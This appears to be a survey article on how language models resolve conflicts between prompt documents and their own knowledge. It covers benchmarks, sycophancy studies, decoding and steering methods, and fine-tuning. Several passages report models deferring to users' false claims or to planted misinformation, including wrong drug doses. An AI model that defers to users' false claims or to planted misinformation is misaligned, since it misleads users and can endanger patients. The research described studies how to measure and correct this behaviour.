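Another view is that a model should follow the document when the prompt says "according to this document" and give the most accurate answer it can when the question is open. Developers can already specify which they want. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told GPT-4 to use only the context, with a loose one, which told it to use reasonable judgement based on its own knowledge. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and this rate fell faster as its confidence in its own answer rose. But many prompts contain only a pasted page and a question,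 with no such instruction.

### Four test cases

Consider four prompts:

- a short story set in a France whose capital is Lyon, with a question about where the king's ministers meet;
- an old software manual with a command that a later release removed;
- a medical leaflet that gives 45 mg as a drug's maximum daily dose, when the correct figure is 30 mg;
- a company policy that staff must file expense claims on paper within three days, which the model finds odd.

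| Case | Context governs | Weigh reliability | Instruction decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Correct: Lyon | Correct only if the model treats the question as being about the story | Correct |
| Old manual | Wrong if the user has the new release | Correct if the model knows which release the user has | Unclear, because "How do I do this?" doesn't name a release |
| False leaflet | Dangerous | Correct if the model knows the dose well | An open question gets 30 mg, but "according to this leaflet" gets 45 mg |
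| Odd policy | Correct | Wrong if the model treats oddness as evidence of error | Correct |

Weighing reliability works for the story and the policy if the model judges each source on the subject in question. The story is a perfect source on its own plot, even though it is a poor one on France. Similarly, a company's handbook is nearly always right about the company's own rules. The model learned from other companies' policies that three days is unusual, which might justify asking whether "3" is a typo for "30", but not replacing the number.

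The manual shows why a model shouldn't always use the newest information. Someone who still runs the old release needs the old command, even if the model has learned the new one. If the prompt doesn't identify the release, the model should ask which one the user has or give both commands.

The leaflet is the hardest case for the rule that a model should rely on whichever source the user names. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose "according to this leaflet" may be about to give that dose to someone. The answer "45 mg" follows the instruction exactly, but the model should add that the usual maximum is 30 mg.

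The best rule is therefore probably to use the instruction to determine whether the question is about the story, the company or the real world. If it is about the real world, the model should then weigh the reliability of its sources.

### Weighing two sources

Suppose that a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 2%, and that a document gives B. Documents of this kind are right 80% of the time, and a wrong one would give B one time in ten. As in the odds rule used earlier, each answer's score is its prior probability times the chance that the document would give B if that answer were true:

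A: 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.018

B: 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

A stays ahead by 53% to 47%, leaving out the other possible answers, which would have about 4% between them. If such documents are right 95% of the time, A scores 0.0045 and B scores 0.019, so B leads by 81% to 19%. The two answers are level when documents are right about 82% of the time.

The result also depends on how often wrong documents make this particular mistake. The table shows B's share of the combined score.

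| Documents that are right | Wrong ones give B 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 47% | 15% |
| 95% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 96% | 81% |

A prompt that repeats a common misconception is weak evidence against what the model already knows. Pages that get Australia's capital wrong are likely to name Sydney, so another page naming Sydney adds little evidence that Sydney is the capital. Planted misinformation is also weak evidence, because an attacker chooses the false answer on purpose.

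In practice, the model's own probabilities may be the least reliable part of the calculation. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o's answers without a document had an average token probability of 67.5%, but only 46.7% of them were correct. If A's true chance in the example is 70% and B's is 6%, then B is more likely than A by 77 to 23 even when documents are right only 80% of the time, but an overconfident model would wrongly keep A.

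A model also shouldn't give one answer without comment when that answer is only slightly more likely to be right. At 53 to 47, it should normally report both answers, and if they are drug doses, the harm from each possible mistake matters as well as its probability.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, also use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer was warranted. They don't claim that models calculate with the rule, and they point out that the quantities it requires are usually unknown. They would judge a change by the evidence available when the model answered rather than by whether the new answer is true, since good evidence sometimes points to a false answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true.

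### How well models weigh documents

Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. They altered the correct answer in each document, with errors ranging from slight to absurd. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still gave the document's answer in 60.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time. Claude followed fewer wrong documents but about as many right ones, which suggests it was better at telling them apart rather than simply favouring its own answers.

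One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It still answered 20 mg when given a document with a blatantly wrong dose of 3, 12 or 300 mg. It switched to the document's answer when that was the correct 30 mg, but also when it was 45 mg, an error that a busy reader could easily miss.

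Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers, as they should. For each 10-point rise in the probability of a model's own answer, the rate at which it followed the document fell by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. But in some subjects, a nearly certain model followed the document almost as often as an unsure one. The documents contained far more errors than ordinary search results would, so these figures don't show how often retrieval misleads people in practice.

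Huang and colleagues asked each question twice, once with a correct document and once with a wrong one, and averaged the two accuracies. With the documents simply added to the prompt, GPT-4o scored 53.9% across six sets of questions. A model that always gave the document's answer would score 50%. With no documents, GPT-4o scored 70.8%.

The result of this comparison depends on half of the documents being wrong. On average, GPT-4o was right 92.6% of the time with a correct document and 15.2% of the time with a wrong one. By these figures, adding a document improves its accuracy when more than about 72% of the documents are correct. Most company manuals should easily pass that threshold, but a collection of forum posts might not.

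One of the six sets used real mistakes from Reddit posts. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of those questions correctly unaided, but only 12.5% when the prompt included a mistaken post. Most of its errors therefore came from wrongly favouring the post over its own knowledge.

Telling GPT-4o that the document might be wrong, and having it judge for itself, raised its overall score by up to 24.2 points, to about 78%. The highest possible score was about 85%, because a wrong document can't help with a question the model couldn't answer anyway. GPT-4o could therefore weigh the sources fairly well, but didn't do so when the prompt simply told it to use the document. (The next section covers prompts of this kind.)

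### When the user makes the claim

Often the user also has an opinion, which may conflict with both the document and the model's knowledge. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. The prompts attributed similar statements to the user, to a document or to both.

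Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training increased the relative influence of documents. In the Llama models, users had about 1.2 times as much influence as documents before post-training and 0.85 times as much afterwards. The difference between documents and users nearly disappeared when the statements included details relevant to the question, so a user who gives such details may have as much influence as a document.

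These documents were no more accurate than the users, though some preference for documents seems reasonable in general. A model needed to tell helpful statements from harmful ones, and most could not. On average, models accepted a correct statement 78% to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer against a false statement only 31% to 41% of the time. Li, Chu and colleagues call such models "impressionable". The prompts gave no information about reliability, so a model could judge a statement only by its own knowledge of the subject.

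Shapira and colleagues tested how a claim's source affects whether newer models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) accept it. They took questions that the models answered correctly and added a false claim to the prompt, attributed to various sources. The models accepted the claim far more often when it came from an expert or reference work than when it came from a user. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as a percentage, the models accepted the claim more often as that percentage rose. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

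These results suggest that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, comes at least partly from weighing evidence poorly rather than from trying to please the user. In another test that supports this view, the models deferred to the user about equally often whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

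A model that resists users may also resist good corrections. In a comparison where half of the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same claims came from credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 rejected many corrections it should have accepted, although it looks better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone.

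Shapira and colleagues found the same link between deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections inside two small open models. They set 1,000 weights to zero, chosen only because they supported deference to users. The models then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

### False rules taught by example

Demonstrations can mislead a model too. Li, Liu and colleagues built FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 prompts that each teach a false rule through consistent worked examples. It covers 700 false theories in seven subjects, from physics to history, with five versions of each. Some of the theories are pseudoscience from the internet, and the researchers invented others in the same style.

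In one prompt, a user describes a personal theory of "motion force", calculated as mass times final velocity divided by time, and includes three worked examples. The user then describes a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, and asks for the actual average net force on it. The user's formula gives 4 × 18 ÷ 3 = 24 newtons. The correct calculation uses the change in velocity and gives 4 × (18 − 12) ÷ 3 = 8 newtons.

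The main score, the "Reality Rate", is a memorisation ratio, meaning the share of true answers among all answers that are either true or follow the false rule. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of six leading models, at 55.1%. Kimi K3 scored 44.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%. The list includes no GPT-6 or Claude model.

The researchers also tested Qwen3 models without post-training. As model size increased from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the score on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. The Reality Rate was also about 27.6% for the 4-billion and 8-billion versions, so it stayed roughly flat until the largest model. Larger models clearly learned more from demonstrations without getting better at rejecting false ones, but the evidence that they got worse is weak.

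The demonstrations had much more effect than the user's statement of the theory. Removing them raised the Reality Rate by an average of 30 points, compared with 8 points for removing the statement.

One reasonable objection to this benchmark is that someone who writes out three examples and ends with "Answer:" may want the pattern continued, as in any other prompt with demonstrations. The researchers reply that the wording shows the rule has no authority, because the user calls it "a theory I developed" and asks for the "actual" force on a "real object". But the user also professes to believe that the theory applies to actual objects, and nothing in the prompt marks the rule as false.

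For the motion-force question, 8 newtons is the better single answer, because the user asks about a real object. The most useful reply would give both numbers and explain why they differ, but the benchmark has no category for that. A score of 55% may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about what the user wants. Researchers could measure this by ending the same prompt with either "according to my theory" or "according to standard physics". A model that switches correctly between 24 and 8 understands the difference, even if it sometimes misreads the original wording. (A later section covers J-ICL, the researchers' training method for this problem.)

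### Telling the user about a conflict

Luo and colleagues argue that a model should tell the user when its sources disagree, as well as choose the right source. Besides the multiple-choice test described earlier, they gave five models realistic writing tasks based on false documents. Some tasks had low stakes, such as updating personal notes, while others had high stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet that readers would assume an expert had checked.

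The researchers expected a careful model to carry out fewer of these tasks, and to point out more conflicts, when the stakes were higher or the false claim appeared in a more credible format, such as an encyclopedia article instead of a social media post. None of the five models fully met these expectations. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused high-stakes tasks. Either response can keep a wrong dose out of a leaflet, but a corrected draft is usually more useful.

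The expectation about format is compatible with the reliability calculation, in which a more credible source deserves more trust. A professional format is some evidence that a claim is true. But if the model still judges the claim to be false, the warning matters more, because the format makes readers more likely to believe the claim.

### Developers' published rules

Some leading developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer response.

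OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by their authority. This ranking fits the view that the instruction should determine whether a model trusts the prompt over its own knowledge, but it doesn't settle which facts to believe. For example, a clinic's manager has the authority to ask for a leaflet in plainer English, but that doesn't make 45 mg a safe dose.

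Two later clarifications address the question more directly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update lets models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, if this matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would cover a request for help with a dosing schedule based on the 45 mg figure.

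## Can the balance be changed without retraining the model?

Developers can shift the balance between a model's memory and the prompt without retraining the model. They can reword the prompt, adjust the scores the model uses to pick each token, or change the network's internal activity while it runs. Researchers designed most of these methods to make models follow the prompt more closely, which makes answers worse when the information in the prompt is wrong. Some also worsen answers to questions where the prompt and the model's memory don't conflict.

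### Rewording the prompt

The simplest change is to add "based on the given text" to the question. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a fuller instruction and with an opinion-based prompt, which presents the passage as somebody's statement. In one passage, the researchers replaced Lady Gaga, who headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, with "Bosco". The opinion-based prompt put the passage in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asked who performed "in Bob's opinion". OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain question and "Bosco" to the one about Bob. The idea is that a model can answer a factual question from memory, but has to read the passage to find out what Bob thinks.

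The researchers also put up to 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Ordinary demonstrations paired a real passage with the true answer, while counterfactual ones paired an altered passage with the altered answer, which showed the model that it should follow the passage even when the passage is false. The table gives text-davinci-003's memorisation ratio on altered passages, for only the questions it could answer correctly unaided.

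| Prompt | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Written instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Ordinary demonstrations made the model rely more on memory. The passage and general knowledge give the same answer in these demonstrations, so the demonstrations don't show the model which source to use.

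These prompts reduced accuracy only slightly when the passage was unaltered. Without demonstrations, 92.1% of outputs contained the right answer with the plain question, compared with 90.5% with the opinion and instruction combined. The combined prompt also made the model better at declining to answer. On about 50 questions that the supplied documents didn't answer, it chose "I don't know" 88% of the time, up from 31%.

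However, the opinion wording changes the question. "Bosco" is a correct report of what Bob believes, even though the performer was Lady Gaga. If an application then displays the answer without attributing it to Bob, it presents the passage's false claim as fact.

Such wording can't help newer models as much on short passages, because those in Jeripity Venkata's tests already followed a plain instruction to use only the document. It could help more with longer or implausible passages.

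### Asking for a quotation or a statement of the conflict

Prompts also commonly ask the model to quote the relevant sentence from the document before it answers. This might help because, as Sun and colleagues found, contradictions interfere with answering from a passage but not with copying from it. Quoting also repeats the document's claim just before the answer, which tends to make the model rely on the context. Both effects are presumably just as strong when the document is false.

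Asking the model to first state any conflict between the prompt and its memorised knowledge may make it favour its memorised answer, because it then has to write that answer down too, and models are more likely to keep an answer they have already given. The more certain benefit is that the user learns about the disagreement.

The case for both requests is therefore indirect. Zhou and colleagues tested neither.

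### Context-aware decoding

Another approach changes how the model's scores become an answer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token, once with the document and once without it. The difference between the two sets of scores shows what the document changed, and their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), exaggerates that change:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

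The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In one of their examples, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but Meta's LLaMA still answers that the country has won twice. Suppose the scores are as follows, with α = 0.5:

| | "Two" (memorised) | "Three" (context) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the document | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Logit without it | 4.0 | 0 |
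| Adjusted logit | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.0 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.25 |

The document alone cuts the lead of "Two" from 4.0 to 0.5, a change of 3.5. CAD adds half of that change again, 1.75, which puts "Three" ahead by 1.25. The adjustment therefore raises the share of "Three" in the two answers' combined probability from 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.5), or 38%, to 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.25), or 78%.

Now suppose the document wrongly lists four wins, while the model correctly learned three in training. If the scores are the same, "Four" also rises from 38% to 78%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the document is true, so it amplifies errors as much as corrections.

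With α = 1, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on passages altered by entity substitution and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the unaltered passages. The largest FLAN-T5 model, whose instruction tuning included these questions, gained only 4 points on the altered passages and lost 3 on the unaltered ones.

Later tests found much larger losses. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-70B on altered passages and on passages edited to agree with the model's own answers, so that there was no conflict.

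| Decoding | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% | 69.9% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% | 74.6% |

CAD changes the model's predictions even when there is no conflict, though in theory it should not. The formula returns the logits unchanged only if they are the same with and without the document. A document always changes some scores a little, for instance by making its own words more probable, and CAD exaggerates those changes. Wang and colleagues found that it reordered the 20 most probable tokens about as much without a conflict as with one. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, one model using CAD wrote about people who had climbed them.

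### Setting the strength from the disagreement

AdaCAD chooses a new α for each token, setting it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probability distributions with and without the document. This divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the World Cup example, "Two" has 98% of the combined probability of "Two" and "Three" without the document and 62% with it, so α is about 0.17. This raises the share of "Three" from 38% to 53%, compared with 78% at α = 0.5.

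This gentler adjustment explains both AdaCAD columns in the table above. AdaCAD gained less than CAD on questions with conflicts, but lost far less on questions without them. Even with α tuned separately for each question set, CAD averaged 59.2% over five ordinary question sets on Llama-3-8B, compared with 62.6% for AdaCAD.

Related methods use other signals. COIECD, from *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), classifies each token as conflicting or not, then applies a different formula to each group. *CoCoA* (2025) combines several measures of disagreement and confidence. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) adds a bonus directly to the scores of tokens that the source supports. However, the version that sets the bonus token by token was not consistently better when conflicts were strong.

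### Deciding which source to strengthen

The size of a disagreement doesn't show which side is right. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They sorted questions by what each model already knew and paired them with true or false documents. The table gives the share of Mistral-7B's answers that were exactly correct, with 400 questions in each column.

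| Decoding | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 5.3% | 82.8% |
| CAD | 70.5% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| COIECD | 85.0% | 1.0% | 72.8% |
| AdaCAD | 91.0% | 2.3% | 83.3% |
| CoCoA | 55.5% | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 88.0% | 22.5% | 82.0% |

With ordinary decoding, the model already followed the false document nearly every time, and CAD and its relatives eliminated most of the exceptions. More surprisingly, CAD did worse than ordinary decoding even when the document was right. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to damaged text rather than greater reliance on memory. Strong settings made Llama-3-8B copy whole sentences instead of stopping after the answer, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B produced strings of underscores. Exact-match scoring counts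 all of these outputs as wrong.

Adaptive Regime Routing, the researchers' own method, can strengthen the influence of either the document or the model's memory. It compares the model's confidence in its top token with and without the document. If the document makes the model more confident, the method amplifies the document's effect, as AdaCAD does; if less confident, it moves the scores back towards memory. In both cases, the size of the adjustment depends on the divergence.

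In the World Cup example, the top token's probability falls from 98% to 62%, so Adaptive Regime Routing favours memory and cuts the probability of "Three" from 38% to 25%. AdaCAD, given the same scores, raised it to 53%. AdaCAD's adjustment is in the right direction if the document is a genuine update, while Adaptive Regime Routing's is if the document is false. Adaptive Regime Routing in effect relies on the more confident distribution being the more accurate one. This worked on average in these tests, but a persuasive false document could make a model very confident in a wrong answer.

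Its results on ordinary questions were also uneven. Averaged over four standard question sets and the new one, it roughly matched or beat ordinary decoding in all four models, but Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions from search-engine users fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. AdaCAD averaged below ordinary decoding in three of the four models, although it had beaten ordinary decoding in Wang and colleagues' tests, which included a set made up entirely of conflicts.

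### Running the model twice and adjusting heads

Switching attention heads off is unreliable because a head's role can change with the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong designed a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid this problem.

1. Using as few as four examples, JuICE scores each head by how scaling its output up or down changes the probability of the desired answer. It keeps only heads that help, or at least do no harm, in every type of conflict, and picks about five with the best total scores.
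2. The model runs once on the user's prompt, and JuICE saves these heads' outputs.
3. The model runs again, and JuICE adds scaled copies of the saved outputs at the same heads.

The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so changes to early heads can't distort them.

The table shows the results of steering Google's Gemma-2b towards memory, averaged over six kinds of fact. The scores are the share of true answers. All prompts except those in the first column contained a false claim.

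| Method | No conflict | False sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Switching heads off (PH3) | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

PH3, the head-removal method Jin and colleagues developed in the work described earlier, resisted false passages fairly well but lost 17 points when there was no conflict. JuICE avoided that loss, and its heads worked on all six kinds of fact even though the researchers had chosen them using only capital cities.

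Using JuICE to steer Llama-3-8B towards the context instead raised its average over five test sets from 43.4% to 66.8%, compared with 51.2% for CAD. Much of the gain came from prompts that told the model to end proverbs with an unusual word. On passages altered by entity substitution, which are closer to document reading, JuICE scored 35.3%, CAD 34.7% and a simple instruction 33.4%. The tests used base models without instruction tuning, so prompting looks weaker than it would be in a chat product.

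### Steering features and directions

Each number in a network's internal state usually helps represent many things at once, so changing it has many effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the state into a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) uses these features in a method called SpARE. SpARE collects internal activity from cases where the model followed memory or the context, finds the features that go with each choice, and uses them to edit the model's state as it runs to favor one choice or the other.

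Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that SpARE changes too many features. In some layers of Gemma-2-9B, strengthening one well-chosen feature worked better than strengthening everything SpARE had selected. Their method looks for features that many other selected features activate, and needed only eight in that model. It adds each one to the state of the prompt's last token:

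new state = old state + strength × feature's direction

The researchers tested the new method on altered passages where the model had given its memorised answer instead of the one in the passage. On one set, prompting corrected 23% of Llama-3-8B's failures, CAD 8% and SpARE 69%. The new method had the best score for all three models on both sets, and its accuracy was on average 18% higher than that of the best method that steers many features.

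The test used only cases that the model had already got wrong, so a method could only raise the score. The researchers checked separately for harm on ordinary cases and report relatively small side effects. The choice of cases also explains why CAD looks so much weaker here than in its inventors' tests.

A still simpler option is to change the state along a single direction, like the one Minder and colleagues found. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) derived a direction from prompts that stated a claim firmly, such as "The grass is definitely purple", and prompts that called it an unverified rumour. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction to rumour prompts raised the context-following rate from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it from firmly worded prompts cut the rate from 90% to 6%.

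The direction learned from colours worked much less well on other subjects. Firm wording also produced more context answers than rumour wording on questions about what objects are made of. Swapping activity between the two kinds of prompt along a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of that gap, but using the colour direction closed only 9%. A developer would probably need to find a new direction for each task. The test also compared the scores of just 12 colours, so it doesn't show whether such strong steering would spoil longer answers.

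Steering may help less in models that already follow instructions well. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used 80 examples to steer models towards declining to answer or reporting a conflict. The gains were smaller in instruction-tuned models, probably because the prompt alone produced much of the desired behaviour. In the coding exercises described earlier, Bae and colleagues usually failed to steer models away from functions the models knew.

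### Seven methods on the same tests

Most of the results above come from the researchers who invented the winning method. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, provide a more neutral comparison, although it leaves out CAD, AdaCAD, JuICE and SpARE. They tested seven methods on up to 11 models each:

- the best of 12 prompts;
- a "multi-agent" procedure, in which separate calls to the model judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer agrees with it, before the model corrects itself;
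- two versions of PH3, one favouring the context and one favouring memory;
- COIECD;
- ACD, a decoding method that mixes the scores with and without the passage according to how uncertain each set is;
- fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

The passages were helpful, contradictory or irrelevant. A model scored a point for giving the passage's answer when the passage was helpful or contradictory, and for keeping the answer it had given without a passage when the passage was irrelevant.

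Prompting, fine-tuning and the context version of PH3 brought every model close to 100% on contradictory statements from CounterFact, a set of one-sentence facts. They had no comparable success on Wikipedia passages or on DRUID, a set of real claims with evidence from the web. On those two sets, each method's average net gain across all passage types was close to zero, because improvements on one type came with losses on another. PH3's context version did better with contradictory passages and much worse with irrelevant ones, while ACD did the reverse.

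The table shows some of the combinations that no other combination beat on both measures.

| Test | Model and method | Followed relevant passages | Ignored irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Pythia 6.9B, no method | 78% | 91% |
| CounterFact | Pythia 6.9B, prompting | 99.8% | 86% |
| Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuning | 74% | 46% |
| Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, ACD | 68% | 57% |
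| Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, multi-agent | 59% | 73% |

The Pythia rows show the trade-off most clearly because only the method differs between them. Prompting gained 22 points on relevant statements and lost 5 on irrelevant ones. DRUID adds little evidence about distraction because only about 17 of its 4,302 test cases have irrelevant evidence.

Prompting and the multi-agent procedure performed most consistently across the three types of passage, so a developer has good reason to try them first. But a model gets credit for following a contradictory passage even when researchers had made that passage false, so a high score doesn't show that a method would make answers more accurate in practice.

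### Access and cost

Companies that offer models only through an online service often return text without the underlying scores. Their customers can change the prompt, but they would need to run a model themselves to use most of the other methods.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or opinion wording | Text only | Trying out wordings | Almost none |
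| Counterfactual demonstrations | Text only | A set of altered examples | Reading up to 16 more passages |
| Multi-agent checking | Text only | None | Several more calls to the model |
| CAD | Logits | Choosing α | A second run for every token |
| AdaCAD and Adaptive Regime Routing | Logits | None for short answers | A second run for every token |
| Switching heads off (PH3) | Internal activity | About 200 examples | Almost none |
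| JuICE | Internal activity | A few examples, plus more to set the scaling | A second run |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | Internal activity and a trained autoencoder | Examples of both choices | Little |
| Steering one direction | Internal activity | Paired prompts, probably for each task | Almost none |

The second run in CAD leaves out the document, so it takes much less computation than the first when the document is long. JuICE processes the whole prompt both times.

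## Can a model be trained to balance the two sources?

Training can permanently shift the balance, with no need for special prompt wording or extra computation afterwards. The training examples determine which way it shifts. A model trained to give the answer in an altered passage learns to follow passages whether or not they are true. Rewarding only true answers might instead teach it to tell accurate passages from inaccurate ones.

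### Altered passages and irrelevant ones

Longpre and colleagues reduced T5's reliance on memory by adding training passages in which they had replaced the original answer with another name, and treating the new name as correct. But a model trained only on passages that contain the answer may learn to take an answer from any passage, even an irrelevant one.

Knowledge-aware fine-tuning, which Daliang Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds irrelevant passages to the training data to prevent this. The model is trained to give the passage's answer when the passage is relevant but altered, and the answer it already knows when the passage is irrelevant.

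DisentQA, a method from the same year by Ella Neeman and colleagues, trains a model to give two labelled answers, one from the passage and one from memory. Given the altered passage about 1917, the model should answer that the United States declared war on Taiwan according to the passage and on Germany according to its memory. Neither method trains the model to judge whether a relevant passage is true.

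### Arbitrary labels

Ordinary instruction tuning often lets a model ignore the examples in the prompt. Given an instruction to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the model can do so without them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* removes this shortcut by deleting the instruction and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letter strings or words. The model can then work out the right label only from how the examples pair inputs with labels.

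The researchers tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification data sets and tested them on 11 others. Each training prompt gave 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, with labels drawn from about 30,000 symbols. "Foo" might mean a favourable review in one prompt and an unfavourable one in another, so a label's usual meaning never helps. When a later prompt uses "negative" for favourable reviews, the model can treat the word as another symbol and take its meaning from the demonstrations.

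This is why the method restores the ability to follow reversed labels even though the models were never trained on them. The 8-billion-parameter model followed them 26.5 percentage points more often after tuning, and the 540-billion-parameter model 34 points more often. On average, though, the tuned models still did not do significantly better than guessing. Tuning had largely removed their preference for the usual meanings, but they often failed to apply the reversed ones.

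Symbol tuning also affected performance on ordinary prompts, which have an instruction and meaningful labels. On these, the largest model scored 2.2 points higher than its instruction-tuned version, but the smallest scored 6.3 points lower. The researchers suspect that the small model overfitted to the symbols and lost some of its prior knowledge.

### Preferring the context answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used it to make models follow passages with altered facts. In one example passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is the American president. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country. The preferred response reasons from the passage and answers Komšić, while the rejected one reasons from real facts and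 answers Charles III.

The objective compares the model being trained, P, with its original version, P₀:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected))])

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the preferred response's probability and halving the rejected one's cuts the loss to 0.22. The model therefore learns to give the context answer and to avoid the memorised one.

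The table shows how often four models followed the passage on questions that needed a single fact. The prompt in the second column combines the opinion wording with an instruction, as described in the previous section.

| Model | Original | Opinion and instruction prompt | Fine-tuned on preferred responses only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 77% | 63% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 33% | 37% | 70% |
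| Mistral 7B | 39% | 60% | 39% | 79% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% | 58% | 25% | 74% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed so little that its settings may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and scores changed by only about a point on average. But those prompts contained no passage, so the test didn't measure whether the models still reject false passages. They probably reject them less often, because every training pair rewarded the models for following an altered passage.

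The method also doesn't work equally well on every model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested it on questions whose passages contain several altered facts. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's exact-match score from 22.5% to 67.7% but left Qwen3-8B at about 50%. The paper's own method, ProbeRAG, reached 87.7% and 89.7%. It filters out irrelevant statements, uses a probe to mark those that contradict the model's knowledge, and fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty for paying them too little attention:

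loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × (1 − average attention to the marked words)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Like context-aware decoding, ProbeRAG strengthens planted falsehoods as much as genuine corrections.

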